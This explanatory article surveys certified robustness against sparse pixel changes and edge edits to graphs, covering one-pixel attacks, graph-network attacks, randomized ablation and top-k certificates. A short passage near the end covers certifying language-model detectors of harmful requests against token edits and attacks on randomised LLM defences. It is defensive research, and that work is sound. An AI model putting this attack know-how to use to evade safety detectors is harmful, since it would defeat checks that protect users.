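# Certified robustness against sparse and structural perturbations: changed pixels, top-k predictions and graph neural networks

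## What does a certificate against sparse or structural changes promise?

Certified robustness is the study of how to prove that a machine learning model will keep its answer when somebody tampers with its input. The models are mostly classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed set, and the proof, or robustness certificate, must hold for every alteration within a stated limit. Much of the field limits the size of the alteration, so the attacker may change the whole input but only slightly, for example by adding faint noise to a photograph. In a sparse perturbation, the attacker changes only a few features of the input, such as a few pixels, but may change each of them by any amount. Structural perturbations, in which the attacker adds or deletes connections in a network, are similar because a connection is either present or absent and cannot change slightly.

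### One pixel and one citation

An *adversarial example* is a correctly classified input that an attacker has changed slightly, by some measure, so that the model labels it differently. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tested how small the change could be by altering only one pixel per image. They chose the pixel and its colour by differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that generates new candidates from earlier ones and needs no access to the network's internals. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, changing one pixel was enough to push 68.36% of the test images into at least one wrong class. On ImageNet, which has much larger photographs and 1,000 classes, it was enough for 16.04%.

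Attacks have improved since. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents a search that uses the network's gradients to suggest pixels and keeps a change only if it brings the image closer to misclassification. With ten pixels to change, it leaves an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correct on 0.1% of the images. Training against faint, spread-out changes helps surprisingly little. Four networks trained that way stayed correct on 6% to 12% of the images when the attacker could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. The better of two networks trained against few-pixel attacks stayed correct on 58%.

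The other kind of input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. The usual test case is Cora, a citation graph. The version used by Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* has 2,708 scientific papers and 5,429 citation links, and the task is to predict which of seven topics each paper belongs to. A graph neural network (GNN) does this from a paper's words and the papers linked to it. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran the well-known attacks on GNNs under the same conditions. Depending on the attack, one added or deleted edge made a graph convolutional network, a simple and widely used GNN, misclassify between 26% and 32% of the target papers, all of which it had classified correctly before. Most targets were extreme cases, with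 very many or very few links or a very confident or very uncertain prediction, so these are not the rates for an average paper.

Changing an edge affects predictions through *message passing*, in which every node combines its neighbours' current representations with its own at each layer. In a toy two-layer network, each paper has a single number, positive for biology and negative for physics, and each layer replaces that number with the average over the paper and its neighbours. Papers A and B are linked and both start at +1. Paper C has no links and starts at −8. Without an attack, A stays at +1 through both layers. If an attacker adds a link between B and C, A is still at +1 after the first layer, but B moves to (1 + 1 − 8)/3 = −2. After the second layer, A is at (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the model classifies it as physics, even though the attacker didn't change A's words or links.

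*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) treats this reach as peculiar to attacks on graphs. The reach is limited, since a network with two layers can carry a disturbance at most two steps. Having many neighbours also protects a node. If A had nine more neighbours, all at +1, the same forged link would leave it at (1 − 2 + 9)/11, or about +0.73, and it would still be classified as biology. This fits the finding by Ngo and colleagues that attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes, even in networks without any defence.

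### What the guarantee states

Defences that merely survive the known attacks have a poor record, because somebody usually finds a better attack. A certificate does not depend on which attacks people have thought of. It starts from a *threat model*, the exact set of inputs that the attacker can reach from a given input x. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, write this set as a ball B_r(x) of radius r, and define a certificate for a classifier f as a yes-or-no test with one property:

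cert(x) = 1 implies f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B_r(x).

A certification method must be *sound*, meaning that it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example, but it need not be *complete*. When it fails to certify an input, an adversarial example may exist, or the method may just be too weak to rule one out. Much of the progress in this field consists of certifying inputs that earlier methods were too weak to certify.

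The *certified radius* of an input is the largest r for which the answer is still yes. To score a model on a whole test set, researchers report its *certified accuracy* at r. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) defines this as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and 60 of those have a certified radius of at least five pixels. Its certified accuracy at 5 is 60%. The other 20 correct images may or may not withstand a five-pixel attack. If an attack breaks 12 of them, the true accuracy under the worst five-pixel attack is between 60%, the lower bound from the certificates, and 68%, the upper bound from the attack.

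In practice, the defender sees only the input that arrives, which an attacker may already have changed. The defender therefore has to certify the received input by checking that every clean input the attacker could have started from would get the same label. With changed pixels, starting from the received input instead of the clean one makes no difference, because if x′ is five pixels away from x, then x is five pixels away from x′. It does make a difference when the attacker can only delete edges. Getting from the received graph back to the original then means adding edges, so the certificate must cover additions. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set that the defender has to check the inverse ball.

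### Counting changes

Certificates against sparse attacks measure closeness by the *l0 distance*, the number of features in which two inputs differ, regardless of the size of each difference. For a sentence, this is the number of changed words, as in *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for language models. For an image, papers count either changed pixels or changed channels, of which a colour pixel has three (red, green and blue). Levine and Feizi count a pixel once however many of its channels change, and note that some earlier work counted channels separately. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 1,024 features if one counts pixels and d = 3,072 if one counts channels.

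Counting channels instead of pixels can triple a reported radius. An attacker who repaints r pixels can change 3r channels, so a certificate that counts channels must reach 3r before it covers r pixels. A radius of five channels therefore covers only one pixel. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies this conversion when comparing methods that count differently. A radius of five pixels also covers any five channels, because five altered channels sit in at most five pixels.

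Even a small l0 distance can contain too many images to check one at a time. There are about 9 × 10¹² ways to pick five pixels from a CIFAR-10 image, and each pixel can take some 16.8 million colours, which makes around 10⁴⁹ altered images. The set of inputs within a given l0 distance, called the l0 ball, is also not convex, which means that a point halfway between two of its members can lie outside it. If one image changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, both are at distance one from the original, but the image halfway between them differs from the original in both pixels and is at distance two. The balls for the more common distances are convex, and *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) notes that many verification tools rely on linear bounds that suit convex sets.

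Graphs fit into the same scheme once one writes them as vectors. The *adjacency matrix* of a graph has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. If edges have no direction, the half of the matrix above the diagonal contains all the information, and Wang and colleagues read it off as one long binary vector. With four nodes the vector has six entries, for the pairs 12, 13, 14, 23, 24 and 34. A ring that runs 1–2–3–4 and back to 1 becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1). Delete the edge 12, add the edge 13, and the vector is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1), at l0 distance two from the ring. Each added or deleted edge changes exactly one entry. (In the full matrix every undirected edge appears twice, so here too one has to know what a paper is counting.)

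For Cora, the vector has 3,665,278 entries, of which only 5,429 (about 0.15%) are 1, so almost every change the attacker can make is an addition. A single budget r obscures this imbalance by counting additions and deletions alike. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the attacker separate budgets of at most r_a additions and r_d deletions. An ordinary l0 certificate for r then amounts to certifying every split with r_a + r_d = r. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses a narrower threat model, which also caps the number of changes at each node and lets the attacker change only a listed set of "fragile" pairs. A certified radius of ten is a stronger guarantee when the attacker can make all ten changes around one node than when a cap forbids it.

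### Which prediction, and when the attacker acts

In *node classification*, as on Cora, the model is given one graph in which some nodes are labeled for training, and it predicts the labels of the others. A certificate covers the prediction for a particular node, but the attacker's changes may be anywhere in the graph. In *graph classification*, the model gives one label to an entire graph. MUTAG, a common test set, has 188 molecules with 17.9 nodes on average. Changing fifteen edges barely alters Cora but could turn a MUTAG molecule into a different molecule, so radii from the two tasks are not comparable.

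The timing of an attack also matters. In an *evasion* attack, the model has already learned from clean data and the attacker alters its later inputs. In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker alters the training data, which damages the model itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), the first study of attacks on graph neural networks, covered both. The two are easy to confuse in node classification, because training and test nodes are in the same graph and one forged edge can be used for either. Poisoning tends to do more harm. Ngo and colleagues tested Nettack, the attack from the 2018 paper, with one edge changed per attack. Averaged over three citation graphs and four types of GNN, it caused 27.76% of targets to be misclassified by evasion and 32.48% by poisoning.

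A certificate against evasion treats the trained weights as fixed, so it does not protect against an attacker who altered the training data. Certifying against poisoning requires treating the whole training set as the input and training plus prediction as the function, and this function is much harder to analyze.

### Proof by analysis and proof by vote

There are broadly two ways to obtain a certificate. One is to analyse the equations of a specific network and bound its output over the whole ball. Such certificates are usually *deterministic*, meaning that they hold without exception if the mathematics and the code are right. But they require full access to the weights, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that they often need reworking when a network gains a new type of layer. For a GNN, the analysis has to cover every route by which an edge could influence a node.

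The other way is *randomized smoothing*, which works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the input, alters each one at random, runs the original model (the *base classifier*) on every copy, and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new model, called the *smoothed classifier*. The *vote share* of a label y, written p_y(x), is the probability that the base classifier gives y to a randomly altered copy of x.

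Voting leads to a proof because, as Levine and Feizi explain, random alterations that are large compared with the attacker's change make it hard to tell which input a copy came from. Almost any copy of the tampered input could as well have been a copy of the original, so the votes on the two cannot differ much. Suppose one can show, from the randomisation alone, that r changes move no vote share by more than some amount Δ. A label with

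p_y(x) − Δ > 1/2

then keeps its majority whatever the attacker does with those r changes. Say the leading label has a vote share of 0.80. If Δ is 0.25 for three changed pixels, the label is left with at least 0.55 and the certificate holds. If Δ is 0.31 for four, the guarantee stops at 0.49, and the certified radius is three. All the difficulty lies in choosing a randomisation for which Δ grows slowly with r while the base classifier can still recognise the copies.

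The argument does not depend on how the base classifier works internally. This is a large advantage for graphs, and Bojchevski and colleagues give it as the reason smoothing suits GNNs, since there is no need to analyze message passing. But a certificate based only on the vote share must hold for the worst base classifier that could have produced that share, and the real one may be far more robust. A certificate is *tight* if it cannot be enlarged using the same information, because for any larger radius some base classifier with the same votes would fail. A tight certificate can still be pessimistic about the real classifier. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which may well be less accurate than the original model because it relies on damaged copies of the input.

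Most smoothing certificates are *probabilistic*, because the exact vote shares can't be computed and have to be estimated from a sample. Jia and colleagues draw 100,000 copies per image and compute bounds on the vote shares that fail with probability at most α = 0.001. This α limits the chance of an unlucky sample, not the attacker's chance of success. If the bounds are correct, no attack within the radius works. Over their 500 test images, the expected number of faulty certificates is at most 0.5. When there are few enough possible copies to run them all, the vote is exact and the certificate is *deterministic*.

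Some recent work weakens the guarantee to save computing time. The method of Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantees only that, on average, at most a chosen share of future inputs will pass the test even though an attacker has flipped their label. For small, spread-out changes to ImageNet pictures and a share of 5%, this cuts the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network to one, but the portion of images that pass falls from 70.06% to 56.11%. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the application, because a guarantee about the average gives no assurance about any one input. Someone whose loan application or scan is at stake may reasonably want the older kind of guarantee.

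### Why certificates for faint changes convert badly

Since so many certificates already exist for faint changes, it is natural to ask whether one could simply reuse them. They mostly refer to the *l2 distance*, the ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in every channel, add up the squares and take the root. If channel values run from 0 to 1, no channel can change by more than 1. A colour pixel then adds at most 3 to the sum, and r pixels add at most 3r. Every image that differs from the original in r pixels or fewer therefore lies within an l2 distance of

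√(3r),

and an l2 certificate with that radius covers all of them. So the conversion is valid. The trouble is the price, for one pixel already requires a radius of √3, about 1.73, five pixels require 3.87 and ten require 5.48.

Current l2 certificates fall far short of this. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output cannot change faster than their input, which gives a deterministic certificate in one run. Their best CIFAR-10 model has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, the largest of the three radii they test on that dataset. On ImageNet they reach 22.4% at a radius of 1. Both results are strong for l2 certification, but neither radius covers an arbitrary change to one colour pixel.

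The formula assumes that each channel can change by the full range from 0 to 1, so it gives a larger radius than some images need. The channels of a mid-grey pixel can change by at most half that range, and if the whole image is mid-grey, the radius for one pixel drops to 0.87. But the attacker chooses which pixel to change, so the radius is still 1.73 if the image contains even one black or white pixel.

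A more serious problem is that the l2 ball also contains many changes that an attacker limited to one pixel cannot make, and the l2 certificate has to cover them all. At a radius of √3 (about 1.73) around a CIFAR-10 image, the ball includes every image in which all 3,072 channel values have shifted by 1/32, about eight of the 255 steps of brightness, because 3,072 × (1/32)² = 3. It also includes countless mixtures of many moderate changes. In the comparisons by Jia and colleagues, converted l2 certificates perform far worse than smoothing that deletes random pixels, a method designed for l0 changes.

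The l2 distance is easier to calculate for graphs, since flipping one entry of a binary vector moves it by exactly 1 and r flips move it by √r. But smoothing for l2 distance adds Gaussian noise to every feature, and an adjacency vector with entries like 0.37 or −0.2 does not describe any graph. Wang and colleagues therefore dismiss continuous noise as meaningless and flip entries at random instead, so that each noisy copy is itself a graph.

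## How does deleting random pixels certify a prediction?

Certifying a prediction by vote requires random copies of the image that the base classifier can still recognise, but in which a few changed pixels hardly matter. Levine and Feizi's *randomized ablation* (2019) makes such copies by deleting nearly all the pixels at random. If each copy keeps 45 of 784 pixels and an attacker has changed three, about 84% of the copies contain none of the changed pixels. Later papers on few-pixel attacks have often used this method as a baseline.

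### Voting on fragments

Suppose the image has d pixels and each copy keeps e of them. The method picks a set T of e positions uniformly at random and replaces every other pixel with a NULL symbol, which means "no information". The base classifier labels the image from the remaining pixels, and the vote counts its labels over all possible choices of T.

Suppose an image has five pixels and e = 2, which gives ten possible fragments, and the base classifier labels all ten "cat". If an attacker repaints one pixel, four fragments change, because that pixel is paired once with each of the others. The other six are unchanged, so "cat" keeps at least six of the ten votes, whatever colour the attacker chose and however the classifier labels the four altered fragments. If the attacker repaints two pixels, only three fragments stay unchanged, which is too few to guarantee a majority for "cat".

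### How far a vote share can move

The general proof follows the same steps. Let D be the set of r positions at which the original image x and the altered image x′ differ, and use the same random set T for both. Either T misses D completely or it hits at least one changed pixel, so the vote share of a label y splits into two parts:

p_y(x) = P(label y on x, T misses D) + P(label y on x, T hits D)

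p_y(x′) = P(label y on x′, T misses D) + P(label y on x′, T hits D)

When T misses D, the two fragments are identical and the base classifier must give them the same label. The first terms of the two lines are therefore equal. Each of the last terms lies somewhere between 0 and the probability that T hits D, so the two vote shares cannot differ by more than that probability. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things out of n. Of the C(d, e) possible sets, C(d − r, e) miss D, which gives

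|p_y(x′) − p_y(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e).

Δ does not depend on the network, on which pixels changed or by how much, so the method suits attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Fewer changes give a smaller Δ, so calculating Δ for r changed pixels covers every attack on r pixels or fewer.

Levine and Feizi's main example is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28×28 greyscale pixels, so d = 784. They keep e = 45. The binomial coefficients are enormous, but their ratio is a short product with one factor for each changed pixel:

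739/784 × 738/783 × 737/782 × …

After eight factors the product is 0.622, so Δ is 0.378 for r = 8.

For eight changed pixels on MNIST, the majority condition p_y(x) − Δ > 0.5 therefore needs a vote share above 0.878. A radius of four needs only 0.711, while eleven needs 0.980. At twelve, Δ reaches 0.511 and the required share would be 1.011. So even a perfect base classifier, one that recognises every single fragment, cannot get a certified radius above 11. A rough rule for this ceiling is 0.69 × d/e, as long as e is a small part of d. (For MNIST the rule gives 12, slightly too high.)

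The 0.5 condition is stricter than it has to be, because a label can win with less than half the votes. Levine and Feizi also prove a two-label condition,

p_y(x) − Δ > p_z(x) + Δ for every other label z,

which allows for the worst case in which the attacker takes votes from y and gives them to its closest rival. Say the leading label has a share of 0.70 and no other label has more than 0.05. With e = 45, the 0.5 condition certifies three pixels and the two-label condition certifies six. The ceiling stays at 11, since even shares of 1 and 0 satisfy the two-label condition only while Δ is below one half.

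Levine and Feizi nevertheless use the 0.5 condition in their experiments, because they can only estimate the shares, and the two-label condition needs estimates that hold for all labels at once. With many labels, as on ImageNet, the extra uncertainty can cancel the gain.

### Estimating the votes

MNIST has about 4 × 10⁷³ possible fragments per image at e = 45, so nobody can count all the votes. Levine and Feizi take over the sampling procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, had designed for Gaussian noise. For each image it works as follows:

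1. Draw 1,000 random fragments, run the base classifier on them and select the most common label.
2. Draw 10,000 new fragments and count how many of them get the selected label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on the label's true vote share.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, report the largest r for which the bound minus Δ is still above 0.5. Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be new because the top label in the first sample may have received some of its votes by chance, and reusing that sample would tend to overstate the label's share.

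The lower bound comes from a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact method for yes-or-no counts. If k of n fragments get the label, the bound is the share p at which a count of k or more would have a probability of exactly α. Levine and Feizi set α, the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, to 0.05. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the bound is about 0.895, enough for a certified radius of eight on MNIST. With 8,800 votes, the bound falls just under 0.875 and the radius is seven. A true share of 0.88 would be enough for eight, so estimating the share from a sample lowers the radius by one pixel here.

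Sampling also keeps the bound below 1, even when all n fragments get the same label. The probability of that result is pⁿ, and setting it equal to α gives a bound of p = α^(1/n), which is 0.9997 for 10,000 fragments. Cohen and colleagues show that for Gaussian noise, where the radius grows without limit as the share approaches 1, sampling severely limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. This matters less for ablation, because the radius already has a ceiling.

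The certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses the exact vote shares. A deployed system has to estimate them by sampling fragments, even for ordinary predictions, and it abstains when the two leading labels are too close to separate. It abstained on 0.45% of clean MNIST images, but an attacker can make abstentions much more frequent. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change just inside the certified radius may leave the right label with barely more than half the votes. The ideal classifier would still be right, but the sampled one would often abstain. They suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading label keeps a clear margin. That radius would be more relevant for a system that must always answer.

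### Blank pixels and training

A neural network takes a number as input at every pixel, so a deleted pixel needs an encoding that differs from black. Levine and Feizi double the channels, turning a grey value s between 0 and 1 into the pair (s, 1 − s). White is then (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5), while NULL, the value for a deleted pixel, is (0, 0). Every real shade has a pair that adds up to 1, so none can be confused with NULL. The same encoding gives colour images six channels instead of three.

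The encoding of deleted pixels matters little. When Levine and Feizi replaced deleted pixels with the average colour of the training images, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The median certified radius fell from eight pixels to seven on MNIST and stayed at seven on CIFAR-10. They argue that few real pixels have exactly the average colour, so the network can still distinguish deleted pixels from real ones.

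Training matters more, because a network trained only on intact photographs is unlikely to recognise one from 7% of its pixels. Levine and Feizi therefore train the base classifier on ablated images, with the same e they use later. To save time, they delete the same positions from every image in a training batch.

On CIFAR-10 the networks overfitted badly. With 75 of 1,024 pixels kept, the base classifier labelled 99.33% of training fragments correctly but only 74.08% of test fragments. This surprised Levine and Feizi, because the network is hardly ever trained on the same fragment twice and never on a whole image. A larger network raised test accuracy to only 75.22%. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, bringing the smoothed classifier to 78.25%. But the certificate depends on the share of fragments from new images that the base classifier labels correctly, so better generalisation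 would increase the certified radii.

### How many pixels to keep, and what it achieved

Keeping more pixels makes fragments easier to recognise but also makes Δ grow faster. On MNIST, e = 10 gives a median certified radius of zero because the classifier is often wrong or unsure. The median rises to eight at e = 40 and e = 45 and then falls. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results and the maximum radius that the 0.5 condition allows for a perfect base classifier.

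| Images | Pixels kept (e) | Accuracy without attack | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (d = 784) | 25 | 93.05% | 5 | 21 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (d = 1,024) | 25 | 68.41% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet (d = 50,176) | 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 34 |
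| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 17 |

Networks without this protection reach about 99.1% accuracy on MNIST, 93.02% on CIFAR-10 and 76.15% on ImageNet. At the settings with the best medians, the guarantee lowers accuracy by a little over two percentage points on MNIST and about fifteen on the other two. On CIFAR-10, that is a large loss for a guarantee that covers seven pixels. The ImageNet figures come from only 400 test images, so the difference between 61.00% and 62.50% could easily be chance.

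Levine and Feizi count a misclassified image as having a radius of minus infinity, so their median is the largest radius at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes that this captures only a small part of the full certified accuracy curve. In an extreme case, ImageNet with e = 500, the classifier gets 52.75% of the images right, so the median over all images barely reflects how robust those correct predictions are. Among the correctly classified images alone, the median is 63 pixels.

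For e = 1,000 and e = 2,000, the medians among correctly classified images are 33 and 16. All three medians are close to their ceilings of 69, 34 and 17. A radius of 33 at e = 1,000 requires a vote share above 0.98, so the base classifier classifies half of these photographs correctly almost every time from 2% of their pixels. A better network would hardly increase the radius for such images. This method can certify them against many more changed pixels only by keeping fewer pixels, and the classifier then gets more of the other images wrong.

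*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports ablation's certified accuracy against changes to any 25 pixels. On CIFAR-10, it is 13.28% when ablation keeps 25 pixels and zero when it keeps 50, because keeping 50 makes it impossible to certify more than 13 changed pixels. On MNIST, the best result is 7.58%, which comes from keeping only five pixels, and that classifier is right on less than a third of the clean images.

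### The gap between 8 and 31

Levine and Feizi also tested their MNIST classifier against the Pointwise attack, which needs only the classifier's outputs, with ten random restarts per image. Each query required classifying 10,000 fragments, so they limited the test to 275 images. They counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, but the attack still had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence in the comparison.

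The certified median is 8, so the true median should lie between 8 and 31, allowing for the smaller sample of attacked images. Part of the gap comes from the method itself, because with e = 45 no certificate can exceed 11. With 31 changed pixels, about 85% of the fragments contain at least one of them, and the proof assumes the worst case, in which every such fragment switches to the wrong label. A real network does not misclassify all of these fragments, because on average they have about two altered pixels among 45, and many will still look like the right digit.

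The rest of the gap may exist because the attack was too weak. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that randomness in a defence can make attacks harder to find without removing the weaknesses they exploit. Their own attack left several randomised defences of language models more than 60% robust, though they expected the true figure in that setting to be quite low. That evidence is about text, but the Pointwise attack faced the same kind of randomness, and a stronger attack on ablation might well need to change fewer than 31 pixels.

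### Why blanks work better than random colours

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) replaces random features with random values instead of blanks. Its median certified radius was four on MNIST and one on ImageNet, against eight and sixteen for ablation. Ablation's medians didn't change when Levine and Feizi matched the sample sizes, but the comparisons are still not quite fair. Lee and colleagues reduced MNIST to pure black and white, which makes it a different task. On ImageNet they counted colour channels, so their median of one doesn't cover an arbitrary change to one whole pixel, and the comparison understates ablation's lead.

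Jia and colleagues later compared the two methods by the number of whole pixels changed. On CIFAR-10 with one changed pixel, certified accuracy was 18.8% for random replacement and 70.4% for ablation. On ImageNet with five changed pixels, the figures were 7.0% and 58.6%.

This is because the base classifier can identify blank pixels and ignore them, but it can't distinguish a random colour from an original one. Levine and Feizi quantify this using *mutual information*, the average number of bits the altered copy provides about the original image. They take an image of ImageNet size, count channels separately to match Lee and colleagues, and require both methods to certify one changed channel at the same vote share, 0.596. Random replacement can then keep each of the 150,528 channels with a probability of 10%, while ablation can keep 14,521 channels, or 9.6%.

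Each channel that ablation keeps has one of 256 values and so provides 8 bits, which makes 8 × 14,521 = 116,168 bits. With random replacement, the viewer has to allow for a 90% chance that any given value is false. If κ = 0.1 is the probability of keeping a value, each channel provides

log₂ 256 + κ log₂ κ + (1 − κ) log₂((1 − κ)/255) ≈ 0.336 bits,

or about 50,590 bits for the whole image. Ablation keeps slightly fewer original values but more than twice the information. The calculation assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which is plainly false for photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Levine and Feizi say so themselves. It therefore illustrates the mechanism but can't predict the size of the advantage in practice.

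Chen and colleagues provide a check on this explanation. They study text, where an attacker replaces *tokens*, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. They compare two defences, one that masks each token with a fixed probability β and one that replaces it with a random token with probability β. For masking, they derive nearly the same bound as Levine and Feizi, with 1 − β^r in place of Δ. They prove that, at the same β and the same vote share, random replacement certifies at least as large a radius as masking, for any β up to the point where a replaced token carries no information about the original. The advantage of masking therefore has to come from higher vote shares rather than from the proof, which fits the account in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) that ablation does better because the base classifier can tell exactly which pixels are original.

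### What later work improved

Some of the early figures were low because Levine and Feizi bounded only the leading label's share of the votes, in effect assuming that all remaining votes went to a single rival. Jia and colleagues also estimated the rivals' shares. With the same networks and sample size, this raised certified accuracy from 70.4% to 74.6% for one changed pixel on CIFAR-10, and from 58.6% to 60.8% for five changed pixels on ImageNet.

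Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, reran ablation with this improved analysis and chose e again. The median rose from 8 to 10 pixels on MNIST and from 7 to 10 on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell on both because the best settings now kept fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, the best setting kept 15 pixels, and accuracy without an attack was 64.7%, below the 78.25% that Levine and Feizi had reported at a median of 7. Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method, which avoids random sampling, reached medians of 12 and 13.

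Ablation did much worse on tables of data. When the task was to predict a temperature to within 3 °C from 128 features such as date and location, the median certified radius was a single feature. Many pixels in an image repeat what their neighbours show, so a small fraction is often enough to classify it, but a weather record has much less redundancy. The best setting kept 45 of the 128 features. At that rate Δ is already 0.58 for two changes, so the largest radius that could be certified is one.

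*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies slow prediction and certification as the main weakness of smoothing in general. On a desktop computer with a good graphics card, Hammoudeh and Lowd needed 0.68 seconds to certify an MNIST image with ablation and 5.4 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image. Prediction without a certificate can be much faster. With Gaussian noise on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify a photograph but only 0.15 seconds to classify one from 100 noisy copies, though with so few copies the classifier abstained on 12% of the images.

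Chen and colleagues later applied the same idea to language models, masking tokens instead of deleting pixels to certify detectors that flag harmful requests. The average certified radius is 2.00 tokens with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the detector, and 1.00 with the smaller Vicuna-7B. These radii are small partly because the requests are short. By the researchers' own annotation, changing about three tokens is on average enough to remove the harmful meaning.

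The radii also depend on an unusually low threshold. The detector masks only 10% of the tokens and raises an alarm when the average score over the masked copies exceeds 0.000046, where 1 means certainly harmful. If the original request has a perfect score, r changed tokens could lower the average to 0.1^r. That is 0.0001 for four tokens, still above the threshold, and 0.00001 for five, so the detector can certify at most four changed tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, as in image classification, it could not certify even one. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing the detector on harmless prompts, but they note that this does not give an independent estimate of how often it would raise false alarms in general use.

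## How far can a label be kept in the top-k list?

Many systems return several answers, such as an image-recognition service that reports the three most likely labels. An attack that moves the right label from first place to second does little harm there, so the relevant measure is how many pixels an attacker has to change to push the label off the list. The same votes can certify that the label stays first when up to two pixels change and that it stays in the top three when up to five change.

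### One label, not the whole list

Under randomized ablation, a top-k prediction is the set of k labels with the largest vote shares. The certificate guarantees that a single label l stays in this set no matter which r pixels the attacker changes. It does not guarantee which other k − 1 labels are in the set or how the labels are ranked.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions apps that identify medicinal herbs from photographs, where an attack could put a toxic herb at the top of the list. A top-k certificate for the right herb does not rule this out, because the right herb can stay on the list below the toxic one.

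In experiments, l is the true label of the test image. The certified top-k accuracy at r is the share of test images whose true label provably stays on the list after any r changes. A model can score above zero while ignoring the image. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that always listed the same three labels would have a certified top-3 accuracy of 30%, however many pixels the attacker changed. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, such a model would score only 0.3%.

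### The first theorem, for faint changes

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the first top-k certificate. They smooth with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and measure changes by l2 distance. Write p_l for the vote share of l, take the k rivals with the largest shares, and let S_t be the sum of the t smallest shares among those k. The certified radius R is the solution of

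Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(S_t) + R/σ) / t,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The left side is the lowest share to which l can fall. The right side is an upper limit on the share of the weakest of the k rivals. Beyond the point where the two sides meet, all k rivals may have overtaken l. For k = 1 the equation gives the radius that Cohen and colleagues had found for first place.

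Suppose l has a share of 0.50 and its rivals have 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.17 for keeping l in first place and 0.34 for keeping it in the top three. On ImageNet, at an l2 radius of 0.5, Jia and colleagues reach a certified accuracy of 46.6% for the top label, 57.8% for the top three and 62.8% for the top five. But certifying against an arbitrary change to one colour pixel requires a radius of 1.73, so sparse attacks need a separate theorem.

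### Three kinds of ablated copy

In the later l0 paper, Jia and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with ablation. Let x be the clean image and x′ a version with r changed pixels. Every ablated copy of either image belongs to one of three regions:

- A contains the copies that can come only from x, because they show at least one of the r pixels with its original value.
- B contains the copies that can come only from x′, because they show at least one of those pixels with its new value.
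- C contains the copies that can come from both, because they show none of those pixels.

All copies of an image are equally likely, so a random copy of x falls in A with probability Δ, the chance from the previous section that the e kept pixels include a changed one. A random copy of x′ falls in B with the same probability. Each falls in C with probability 1 − Δ.

The next step uses the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. The worst case is a base classifier that gives l a share p_l of the votes on copies of x, but as few votes as possible on copies of x′. Such a classifier puts l's votes in region A first, because those copies count towards p_l but never occur once the attacker has changed the pixels. Region A contains a share Δ of the copies of x. The rest of l's votes must go into C, where they survive the attack, so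 l keeps a vote share of p_l − Δ.

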